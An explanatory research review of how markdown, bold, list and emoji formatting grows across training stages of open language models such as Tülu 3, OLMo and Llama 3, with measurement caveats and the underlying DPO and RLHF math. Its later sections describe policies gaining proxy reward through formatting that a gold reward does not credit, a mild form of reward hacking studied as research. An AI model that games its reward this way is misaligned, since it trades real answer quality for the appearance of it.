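# How markdown, list and emoji formatting grows during preference training of language models

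## What counts as formatting, and how is it measured across checkpoints?

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write many of their answers in markdown, which uses ordinary keyboard characters to format plain text. Hash signs at the start of a line make a header, pairs of asterisks around a phrase make it bold, and a hyphen or number at the start of a line makes a list item. The chat window displays these marks as headings, bold type and lists. Researchers often count emoji too, although they aren't part of markdown. Models learn to format their answers during training, and some developers of open models publish the weights they saved along the way. Anyone can then give each saved copy, or checkpoint, the same questions and count the markdown and emoji in its answers.

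Take the question of how to keep basil fresh. A plain answer, invented for illustration, might run: "Trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water and keep the glass out of the fridge." The same advice in markdown might look like this before the chat window renders it:

```
### Keeping basil fresh 🌿
- **Trim** the stems.
- **Stand** them in a glass of water.
- **Keep** the glass out of the fridge.
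```

The second version has eight formatting elements: a header, three bold spans, three list markers and an emoji.

*Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook on training from human feedback, reproduces explanations of reinforcement learning from human feedback by two checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earlier checkpoint wrote four paragraphs of prose without markup. The later one, which had gone through preference training, gave similar information at greater length, with 15 bold spans and 13 list markers. One hand-picked example proves little about how common the change is, so formatting needs to be counted across many responses.

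### From raw text to a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the web and from code repositories, where markdown is common, so the base model can already write markdown. But it doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers teach it to do so through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, including their layout.

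The next stage is preference optimization, in which people, or a language model acting as judge, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to beat the other one and may itself be wrong. Some projects collect graded ratings but reduce them to a win or loss before training. The record is therefore the same whether a rater picks a bulleted answer because it is easy to skim or because it is correct. Lambert lists formatting habits among the biases that can enter through this data.

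Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model refitted to output a single score for an answer. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise wins into ratings. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it sets

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

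The chance that one answer wins depends only on how far its score $r$ exceeds the other's. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all pairs. If bulleted answers win more often than chance, for whatever reason, giving bullets higher scores lowers this loss.

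Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model itself, which the literature calls the policy. In the runs that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, the policy writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step. The reward model scores them, and the update makes answers that beat the others on the same prompt more probable. The objective is

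$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is its starting point (usually the SFT checkpoint), and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from that starting point. The policy should earn as high a score as it can, less a charge for every unit of drift, and $\beta$ sets the charge. The best possible solution has a simple form:

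$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\beta = 0.005$, the value in these runs, a lead of 0.01 standard deviations in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 7.4. A run of a few hundred steps may not reach this optimum. SFT matters because training multiplies probabilities that already exist, so the reward can amplify a formatting habit that the SFT checkpoint shows only occasionally.

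Direct preference optimization (DPO) targets the same optimum without a reinforcement learning loop. Solving the last formula for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, so developers can train the policy directly on the pairs. Training widens the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected answers, relative to the starting model. A reward model may still label the pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the training pair. An online variant repeats this cycle with new answers from the current policy.

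Many recent training recipes end with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. This stage rewards correctness and does not directly reward bullets. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training for three open model series that follow this sequence (Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B).

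### Reward that quality does not back

The score that training optimizes is called the proxy reward, because it stands in for what people want. To check whether a rising proxy reward reflects better answers, an experiment needs a second score that training doesn't use. Wang, Du and colleagues use the average score from two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, and call it the gold reward. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so raw scores from two reward models have no common zero or unit. The researchers therefore express each reward model's scores in standard deviations from its average on one reference set, the pooled answers of their three SFT policies.

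Subtracting one from the other gives what they call rent, a term from economics for income that no contribution backs:

$$\text{rent} = z_{\text{proxy}} - z_{\text{gold}}$$

If an answer scores 1.5 standard deviations above the reference on the proxy reward and 0.9 above it on the gold reward, the gap between the two is 0.6 standard deviations. The gap is negative when the answer scores higher on the gold reward than on the proxy. Researchers measure a feature's effect on a reward model's score in the same unit, by deleting the feature, keeping the rest of the answer, and averaging the drop in score.

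The reliability of rent depends on the gold reward. The two gold models correlate at 0.925 on the reference answers, and two judge models from an unrelated family agreed with them on 85% and 86% of test pairs, so the gold reward does not just reflect one model's quirks. But the gold models are also trained on preference comparisons, and any bias toward bullets that they share with the proxy cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Low rent on a formatted answer is therefore weak evidence that the formatting helped a reader. The controlled runs in both papers by this group also differ greatly from commercial chat models, since they use policies of one to two billion parameters and English prompts.

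### Finding and counting the elements

Researchers count formatting with short text-matching rules. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) lists the rules used in its study of votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. These rules are simple enough to apply by hand, but their simplicity also leads to predictable errors.

| Element | What the rule matches | What can go wrong |
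|---|---|---|
| Header | One to six hash signs and a space at the start of a line | A comment in Python code looks the same |
| Bold | Text between two pairs of asterisks | Bold written with underscores escapes the rule |
| List marker | A hyphen, asterisk, plus sign or number that opens an item | Bullets typed as "•" escape it |
| Emoji | Characters in the Unicode emoji ranges | An emoji built from several characters may count more than once |

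Markdown also allows more than one way to write the same element. For example, the test document of rumdl, a program that checks markdown files, includes a heading made by underlining a line with equals signs, which a rule that looks for hash signs would miss. These variations matter little if the same rule runs on every checkpoint and the model keeps writing each element the same way. But a switch in bullet style between two stages would look like a change in the amount of formatting.

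Researchers must also decide which text to count. Some models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues remove the marked reasoning because the voter was judging the final answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues count formatting elements per 100 tokens, with headers and bold in one category and list markers in another. In one example they print, their policy had to say how a sentence about a train sliding down a steep incline relates to one about somebody screaming. The 91-token response has four bold spans (the word "cause" twice and the labels "Explanation:" and "Output:") and two bulleted items, which gives about 4.4 header or bold elements and 2.2 list markers per 100 tokens. A row of three hyphens, which draws a horizontal line, counts as neither.

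These numbers correspond to three different measures:

- Prevalence is the share of responses with at least one element of a given kind. The 91-token response counts as a yes for bold and for lists, and a no for headers and emoji.
- Count per response is the average number of elements in an answer, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues call supply.
- Formatting density is the number of elements per fixed amount of text, here per 100 tokens.

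In the same study, policies that had already been through 600 steps of reinforcement learning averaged about 16.5 header or bold elements and 15.5 list markers per response, at a mean length of around 500 tokens. That is roughly three of each per 100 tokens. The short answer about the train has only a quarter as many header and bold elements as this average, but a higher density of them.

So the measures can disagree, and they can disagree about the direction of change. The following numbers are invented.

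| Change between two checkpoints | Prevalence of lists | List markers per response | List markers per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response grows from 200 to 400 tokens and from 6 to 12 markers | 100% → 100% | 6 → 12 | 3 → 3 |
| Every response grows from 200 to 400 tokens and from 6 to 9 markers | 100% → 100% | 6 → 9 | 3 → 2.25 |
| Length stays at 200 tokens; half the responses had 12 markers, now all have 6 | 50% → 100% | 6 → 6 | 3 → 3 |

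The top row matters most in practice, because responses often get longer during preference training. That model's answers contain twice as many bullets at the same density, so whether it has become more heavily formatted depends on which measure is used. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to keep both measures. Eight annotators rated how alike 90 pairs of answers were in form, and their ratings correlated about as strongly with whether both answers used lists (0.59) as with list density (0.55).

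Publications differ in what they report. Wang, Du and colleagues report prevalence, as do Zhang and colleagues. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports both totals and frequencies per token. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, compares the formatting counts of two competing answers. Density can also be calculated in two ways. Suppose one answer has 4 markers in 50 tokens and another has 16 in 950. Pooling the text gives 2 markers per 100 tokens, while averaging the two answers' densities gives 4.8.

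The markup also takes up tokens. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) rendered identical facts in several layouts and found that the markdown version took 1.26 times as many tokens as the plain one. At that rate, adding 20 formatting elements to 100 tokens of content brings the total to 126 tokens, so the measured rate is about 16 elements per 100 tokens instead of 20. The test material was extreme, with every attribute in its own bold bullet, so the distortion should be smaller in ordinary answers.

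### What else moves the numbers

The choice of prompts affects how much formatting a checkpoint produces. For example, requests for recipes or step-by-step instructions invite more lists than small talk does. In the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, emoji appear in about 2% of preferred answers in AlpacaEval and about 1% in UltraFeedback, though the datasets differ in the models that wrote the answers as well as in the prompts. Wang, Du and colleagues give the same 1,000 prompts to every checkpoint. With one answer per prompt, the measured rate of a feature that appears in about half the answers has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a shift of a point or two could be sampling noise. Qiu and colleagues remove explicit style requests, such as "write in bullet points", from the prompts.

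Instructions can outweigh every other influence on formatting. Chat products usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's question, and one sentence about style in it can change the layout of every answer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested twelve models from five providers with an instruction to write prose. Eleven stopped using markdown, and the twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5, still produced 0.9 elements per 1,000 words. Counts from a commercial product with an unknown system prompt therefore describe the product more than the model's weights. The chat template, the fixed layout that separates the user's words from the model's, also matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues first sampled answers without it. They discarded those samples, which had given estimates of how much each feature was worth that were 2.6 to 3.8 times too high.

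Truncation can also distort comparisons across checkpoints, because researchers cap answer length to save computing time, and the checkpoints that write the longest answers are cut off most often. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, Wang, Du and colleagues cut off 13% of OLMo 3's answers after SFT, 41% after DPO and 38% at the final stage. Raising the limit to 3,400 tokens lowered these shares to 5%, 26% and 23%, but changed the rise in formatting prevalence from SFT to DPO by at most 0.7 percentage points in any of the three series. Prevalence is fairly robust to truncation because a single bold phrase near the top of an answer is enough for it to count as formatted. The result is less reassuring for counts, which miss every element past the cut. Excluding incomplete answers, as Qiu and colleagues do, would understate formatting if the longest answers are also the most heavily formatted.

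Another weakness of prevalence is that it cannot exceed 100%. If 90% of a checkpoint's answers already contain bold text, the next stage can raise prevalence by at most ten points, even if it triples the number of bold spans in every answer. A prevalence curve that climbs from 60% to 95% and then flattens could mean either that the model has stopped adding formatting or that it keeps adding more to answers that already had some. Only counts or densities can distinguish the two.

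## At which stage of training does formatting start to rise?

Formatting rose sharply at the DPO stage in all three open model series that Wang, Du and colleagues examined. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the share of answers with formatting grew by 24 percentage points in Tülu 3 8B, 23 in OLMo 2 7B and 15 in OLMo 3 7B. The share then stayed flat through the final stage. The comparison leaves out the base models, but other evidence suggests that these models had already learned to use markdown during SFT, so DPO probably strengthened an existing tendency.

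Each checkpoint answered 1,000 prompts through its own chat template, so the sampling error on a difference between two checkpoints is at most about 2.2 points. Even OLMo 3's rise is nearly seven times that. But each series is a single training run, and another DPO run with different data or settings might have produced a larger or smaller rise. Testing more prompts wouldn't show how much the rise varies between runs.

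The 1,024-token limit may have introduced error for OLMo 3, because it cut off far more of the model's answers after DPO than after SFT. In the other two series, it cut off fewer than 6% of answers at any stage. OLMo 3's unfinished answers rarely repeated themselves and contained no stray reasoning markers, so the model was writing long answers, not getting stuck in a loop. Raising the limit to 3,400 tokens barely changed the rise in formatting, but repetition, resource lists and summaries became 5 to 6 points more common in OLMo 3, probably because they tend to come late in an answer.

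*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The Think models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning. The measured answers have no reasoning markers, so the checkpoints are almost certainly the Instruct ones.

The rise in formatting across the three series doesn't match the growth in answer length. Longer answers have more room for at least one bold phrase or bullet, so they could raise prevalence without a greater tendency to use markdown, but OLMo 3 had by far the largest increase in unfinished answers and the smallest rise in formatting. The 100% ceiling on prevalence may also have limited OLMo 3's rise, if the model already formatted most of its answers after SFT. Given that ceiling and the size of each rise, at most 76% of Tülu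 3's answers, 77% of OLMo 2's and 85% of OLMo 3's can have contained formatting after SFT.

The test prompts could have inflated the rise. They come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts. Tülu 3's DPO data includes 41,635 prompts from a cleaned version of that collection, and OLMo 3's includes 22,303, which its developers list as unused in SFT. The DPO checkpoints had therefore probably trained on many of the test prompts, while the SFT checkpoints had not. Both DPO runs made only one pass through their data, which limits memorization, but the rise might be somewhat smaller on prompts the models had not seen.

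### Why the last stage is flat

Wang, Du and colleagues note that the final stage optimizes verifiable rewards without a reward model. This suggests that formatting stops growing once nothing in training favors it. DPO doesn't use a reward model either, so if this is right, the relevant difference must be that DPO trains on preferences while the final stage trains on correctness.

OLMo 2 fits this account. Its last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the training prompts as two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, and prompts with explicit constraints, taken from the Tülu 3 project. If a constraint requires three bullet points, the program rewards bullet points. Otherwise, a correct answer in plain text gets the same reward as a formatted one. The value function, which predicts how much reward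 an answer will get, starts from a reward model's weights, but the reward itself comes from the program's check. Tülu 3 also ends with RLVR.

OLMo 3 fits this pattern less well because Ettinger and colleagues extended the last stage of training to ordinary chat, where no program can check the answer. The prompts for the Instruct models break down as follows.

| Type of prompt | Number | What earns reward |
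|---|---|---|
| Math | 64,000 (37%) | A final answer that matches the reference |
| General chat | 49,950 (29%) | A score from 0 to 1 by a language model judge |
| Instructions with constraints | 38,000 (22%) | Meeting every constraint |
| Code | 20,000 (12%) | Passing test cases |

The judge is Qwen3 32B, a chat model from Alibaba. It compares answers to some chat prompts with a reference answer, and scores the quality of answers to open-ended prompts without one. Two of the three chat sources include reference answers, so the open-ended prompts are probably the 18,761 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These make up about 11% of the total. A model's scores for chat answers therefore did shape OLMo 3's last stage, but formatting still didn't become more common. A KL penalty can't explain this, because the developers removed it.

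The judge's influence may simply have been small. OLMo 3's algorithm has the policy write a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly the update favors or discourages an answer. If half the answers to a math problem are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. If the judge scores every answer to a chat prompt between 0.7 and 0.8, no advantage in that group can exceed 0.1. Many recipes divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which would make the advantages for the two prompts similar in size. OLMo 3 drops that step, so narrow differences in the judge's scores produce weak updates. The effect on formatting therefore depends on how much the judge's scores varied in practice and whether the judge favored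 formatting at all.

AlpacaEval scores, which come from a model judge comparing chat answers with those of a reference model, are consistent with a weak influence. The length-controlled score of OLMo 3 7B Instruct rose from 21.8 after SFT to 43.3 after DPO, then fell slightly to 40.9 after the last stage. That stage evidently did little to make chat answers more appealing to a judge, even though a judge supplied part of the reward.

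The prevalence of formatting may also have stayed flat because the developers picked the final checkpoint partly by its answer lengths and by trying it out themselves, which could have ruled out versions with excessive markup. Prevalence can also stay flat while the number of bullets per answer grows. OLMo 3 shows that using a judge on some of the prompts need not raise prevalence, but this is a much weaker test than having a reward model score every answer.

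### Where the preferred answers came from

DPO trains a model toward whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If the preferred answers come from a model that uses more markdown, the model being trained can learn to use more of it even when the judge doesn't favor markdown, or when there is no judge. The rise at DPO therefore doesn't show by itself that judges like formatting.

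The Tülu 3 preference pairs could have favored formatting whether or not the judge model did. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the developers drew four models at random from a pool for each prompt and had each write an answer. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Formatting wasn't one of the four criteria, but GPT-4o may still have found neatly divided answers more helpful. The pool also mixed models of different sizes and families. If the strongest models won most often and also used the most markdown, the preferred answers would contain more markdown even if GPT-4o ignored it. OLMo 2 used the same kind of pipeline.

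Tülu 3's version of DPO includes a guard against length bias. Ordinary DPO compares the total log-probabilities of the two answers, and these totals run over more tokens when an answer is longer. The Tülu 3 developers divided each term by the number of tokens in the answer, so that training maximizes the average over pairs of

$$\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

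where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the token counts of the preferred and rejected answers. This reduces the effect of length on the update, but it doesn't change which answer won. A consistent difference in markdown between winners and losers remains in the data, and Tülu 3 had the largest rise of the three.

Ettinger and colleagues built many of OLMo 3's preference pairs without comparing the answers. They took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and assumed that the larger model would usually do better. They call this delta learning because the useful signal lies in the difference between the answers. For other pairs, they used a GPT judge, made sure to include answers from weak models, and took the worst answer as the rejected one.

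Both routes favor longer answers in the OLMo 3 data. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the preferred answer was longer by more than 538 tokens. In a fifth of the pairs without a judge, it was longer by more than 564 tokens, because larger models write longer answers. The developers then limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. A length gap doesn't prove a formatting gap, though the 32B model may also produce more headers and bullets than the 0.6B one.

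In a development experiment, a test checkpoint scored 23.8 on AlpacaEval before DPO. Training on the pairs without a judge raised the score to 46.1, and training on the best set of judged pairs raised it to 47.0. Answers from a larger model were therefore enough to produce nearly all of the gain. AlpacaEval doesn't measure formatting separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from markdown.

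Counting markdown in the preference pairs would be more direct, and OLMo 3's preference data is public. In the pairs built without a judge, any consistent difference in markdown would have to come from the two Qwen models. Until someone separates the sources this way, the checkpoint comparison supports a claim about the DPO stage but gives little evidence of how much of the rise comes from a judge's preferences.

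### Formatting before preference optimization

Base models seem to have few distinctive formatting habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced everything in each answer except the markdown with the placeholder "xxx", then trained a classifier to identify which model had written it. The classifier was right 77.7% of the time for four instruction-tuned models but only 38.5% for four base models (chance is 25% in both cases). On the full text, it identified the base models 87.3% of the time, so they were easy to tell apart by their words.

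*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) takes this result to suggest that base models mostly write plain prose and, as a hypothesis, that post-training determines how much of an existing tendency shows. The classifier gives only indirect evidence that base models write plain prose, because it measures how much the models differ from one another. Four base models that all used bullets heavily and in the same way would be just as hard to tell apart as four that used none.

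*The Announcement Carries the Cue* also cites the same researchers' earlier comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, which found the latent tendency already present before post-training. According to the same work, nobody has measured how wide a range of notation base models can draw on.

A base model is also an imperfect baseline, because it may have learned some conventions of chat answers before SFT. For example, OLMo 3's developers deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, a 100-billion-token phase between pretraining and SFT.

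The best evidence for SFT comes from Qiu and colleagues, who followed OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from the base model through each later stage. They found that conventions specific to each model emerge during SFT, and that preference optimization then reshapes some of them. Their measures cover headers, lists and bold text as well as wording and grammar. However, they measure how far apart answers are, and that distance could grow either because one model added formatting or because it dropped headers that the other kept.

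In finished models, whether an answer has headers depends heavily on which model wrote it, and the use of lists varies less between models. Among 18 recent models in the same study, two answers to the same prompt differed in whether they used headers about 8% of the time when the same model wrote both, and about 40% of the time when different models wrote them. For lists, the figures were 7% and 16%.

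SFT data is a likely source of these habits. Tülu 3's developers generally kept answers written by people or by leading models such as GPT-4o. Where an answer was missing or came from a weaker model, they used GPT-4o to write a new one. For OLMo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The Instruct model also started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, which had been trained on answers from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

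Wang, Du and colleagues trained small policies on 100,000 conversations from the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, and their results give a rough idea of how much formatting such data teaches. Their rule for deleting formatting changed 66.6% of 46,500 outputs. These outputs include both answers selected from the SFT policies and answers written after reinforcement learning, so the level after SFT alone could be different. Still, formatting seems to have been common in models of this kind, even at one to two billion parameters.

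The origin of the SFT answers also makes it harder to separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on preferences before the Allen Institute used their answers as examples. A model that learns to imitate those answers can pick up formatting that preference training encouraged in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even before its own preference optimization begins.

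## How does formatting change during a single preference-optimization run?

Comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO shows how much formatting grew, but not when. Most of the new bullets might appear early, or their number might keep rising until training stops. In an early study of this process, Zhang and colleagues split one training run of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, into rounds and measured how many answers contained bold text or lists along the way.

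The first experiment began with Llama-3-8B-it, Meta's released chat model, which already used plenty of markdown. On the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, 54% of its answers contained bold text and 68% contained a list. On UltraFeedback prompts, the shares were 39% and 53%. The researchers had the model write five answers to each of about 59,000 UltraFeedback prompts, paired the best answer with the worst, and trained the model on these pairs for two passes. This setup is called offline DPO because all the answers come from the starting model, not from the model as it changes during training.

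Four reward models each produced a separate set of preference pairs. Three of the models had been trained on a small number of extra examples that favored bold, lists or both, and the fourth had been trained only on answers without formatting. Bold and lists became more common with all four sets. The axes of the researchers' chart run from about 40% to 65% for bold and from 58% to 70% for lists, so the gains probably did not exceed 25 points for bold or 15 for lists.

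The fourth reward model was trained on preference data with the formatted examples removed, so no formatted answer won a comparison in its training data. Its choices still pushed the policy toward markdown. One possible reason is that the researchers built all four reward models from Llama-3-8B-it, which may already have had a bias toward formatting. Another is that the most thorough of five answers may also tend to be the most structured, in which case even a reward model that gave no credit for bullets would often pick the bulleted answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

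### Starting with almost no bold text

The researchers then switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, a version from the RLHFlow project that had gone through SFT but no preference training. Fewer than 1% of its answers contained bold text. They trained it in three ways, each time with the reward model that favored both bold and lists:

- Offline DPO used answers to 60,000 prompts, all written by the SFT model.
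- Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the latest policy wrote new answers at the start of each round.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, collected 1,024 answers at a time and updated the policy before collecting more.

The table shows AlpacaEval results. The last two rows are public models that other groups trained from the same SFT checkpoint, using reward models fitted to more preference data.

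| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3 |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4 |

Iterative DPO ended with more lists and more bold than offline DPO. PPO clearly exceeded offline DPO only in bold. The two-point gap in lists between PPO and offline DPO could be chance, because with one answer to each of 805 questions, the standard error on a list percentage is about 1.8 points.

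The public models show that large increases don't require a deliberately biased reward model. RLHFlow's run produced more bold than any of the runs by Zhang and colleagues. OpenRLHF's run used PPO, which had raised bold sharply in the other experiment, but it produced little bold and the most lists of any run. The reward model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the training method, although the recipes may have differed in other ways too.

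After its first round, the iterative policy produced responses about as heavily formatted as those of the offline policy, which had trained on three times as many prompts. Their AlpacaEval scores were also close, at 20.7 and 21.4. The additional 40,000 prompts therefore had little effect on offline DPO's formatting or its AlpacaEval score.

If the first round ended near the offline levels, bold gained about 4 points in that round and 23 over the next two, while lists gained about 18 points in the first round and 11 over the next two. Three rounds show only roughly how formatting grows, but they suggest that a rare element can start slowly and then accelerate, while a common one grows from the start.

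### Why new answers speed up the growth

DPO can learn a preference for bold only from pairs in which one answer has more bold than the other. Suppose each answer has the same chance $p$ of containing bold text. The chance that a set of five includes at least one answer with bold and one without is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

At the SFT model's rate of 0.37%, fewer than 2% of prompts produce such a mixed set. Offline DPO collects all its answers at this stage, so its 60,000 prompts yield about 1,100 mixed sets. Iterative DPO gets about 370 in its first round. But once 4.2% of answers contain bold, 19% of prompts produce a mixed set, and the 20,000 prompts in the second round yield about 3,900, more than three times offline DPO's total.

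The SFT model already used lists in 27% of its answers, so 79% of prompts produce a mixed set for lists from the start. This would explain why lists rose early and bold rose late. The estimates for bold are probably too high, because bold is far more common in answers to some requests than others, and a bold answer must also be ranked best or worst to enter a pair, but the contrast between the rounds should still hold.

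Iterative DPO has a further advantage that has nothing to do with new answers. At each round, Zhang and colleagues also made the latest policy the new starting point for the KL penalty. If every round reached its optimum under the same reward, the result after three rounds would be

$$\pi_3(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{3r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds would then have the same effect as one round with a third of the KL penalty. The researchers gave both methods the same number of reward-model scores but did not equalize how far each could drift, so some of the additional formatting may come from a looser penalty. An offline run with a smaller $\beta$ would help separate the two causes, though a looser penalty can't create comparisons that the data lacks.

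*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports similar drift across rounds in a different model, a version of Mistral 7B. The researchers first trained it with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then ran further rounds on 5,000 new prompts each. They asked GPT-4o to infer which features lay behind the preferences. For style, it chose among clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. The mix of features moved further from that of the initial DPO model as the rounds went on.

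This happened both when an outside reward model labeled the answers and when the policy's own probabilities supplied the labels, so a policy can reinforce its own tendencies without an external judge. The study is only indirect evidence about markdown. The overall mix could shift because format's share grew or because another feature's did, and GPT-4o guessed the reason for a preference rather than counting bullets.

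### Six hundred steps of reinforcement learning

Wang, Du and colleagues took much more frequent measurements on much smaller models. They trained two policies, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, against two reward models, one built on each of the same base models. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares answers to the same prompt, much as OLMo 3's does. In each run, the policy generated about 307,000 answers over 600 steps, close to the 300,000 that the reward model scored in the offline DPO run from Llama-3-8B-SFT.

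Every 10 steps, the policy answered 500 prompts from a separate evaluation set. These measurements are still too noisy to show exactly when a gradual rise began. With 500 answers, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If formatting rose by 20 points at an even pace over the run, it would gain only a third of a point between evaluations, and it would take about 100 steps for the change to exceed the noise between two measurements. Averaging the three seeds reduces this noise somewhat.

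Wang, Du and colleagues also tracked how much rent the formatting carried. They divided the average fall in rent when they deleted it by the excess rent, meaning the increase in average rent since the SFT checkpoint:

$$\text{formatting's share} = \frac{\text{mean}\big[\rho(y) - \rho(y')\big]}{\bar{\rho}_t - \bar{\rho}_0}$$

Here $\rho$ is rent, $y'$ is the answer $y$ without its markup, and $\bar{\rho}_t$ is the average rent at step $t$. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, formatting's share rose from −0.20 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 600.

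A negative share means that deleting the formatting increased the rent. This happened at step 100 because the deletion lowered the gold reward more than the proxy reward, which was used for training. By step 600, the deletion lowered the proxy reward more.

The size of the early figure means little, because excess rent is small at the start of a run and dividing by a small number inflates the ratio. If excess rent were 0.1 standard deviations, an effect of only −0.02 would give a share of −0.20. The later figure is a share of a much larger excess rent. The Qwen policy's gold reward rose from about 0.5 to 1.67, which matched 59% of the gain in proxy reward. The remaining gain, roughly 0.8 standard deviations, was excess rent, and formatting accounted for nearly 0.3 standard deviations of it.

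The change of sign is harder to dismiss, since a small denominator can't turn a negative effect into a positive one. More of the same formatting can't explain it either. The reward models and the deletion rule stayed fixed throughout, so if every bullet contributed a constant amount to the score, adding bullets would enlarge the effect without changing its direction. The gold models may reward the first few headers and bullets in an answer but not the twentieth, while the proxy keeps rewarding more. Or the policy may have started to format answers that didn't need it. Counts of elements per answer at each step would help to distinguish these explanations.

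The timing fits either explanation. In the first of the three Qwen runs, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising.

A comparison of paired answers also points to added structure. The researchers collected 228 pairs of answers to the same prompt with nearly equal gold rewards but different proxy rewards. In 120 of the pairs, one answer came from the start of a reinforcement learning run and the other from its end. The rest came from sampling the SFT policies many times. A model judge described the differences without knowing which answer had the higher reward. It mentioned structured formatting in 36% of the pairs, and in 80% of those the answer with the higher proxy reward added it. It also mentioned bulleted key points in 36% of the pairs, and in 71% of those the answer with the higher proxy reward added them. Because the researchers chose pairs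 with unusually large differences in proxy reward, these figures show what answers with high proxy reward relative to gold reward look like, not how much the average answer changed.

Policies can learn a layout much faster when the reward scores it directly. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes a model trained to write peer reviews, with a reward that included a check on section headers and length. That part of the reward stopped rising within the first 100 of 800 steps. A reward model that favors bullets gives a weaker signal, because bullets are only one of many influences on its single score. The comparison is limited because the model, the task and the other rewards all differed. The citation reward also rose from −0.93 to 0.82 within 100 steps, so layout was not the only thing the model learned quickly.

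### Which reward model the policy trains against

Formatting accounted for a large share of the effect in only one of the four combinations. The table also gives the change in average answer length.

| Policy | Reward model | Mean tokens, step 0 to step 600 | Formatting's share of excess rent at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 224 to 420 | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 224 to 308 | 8% |
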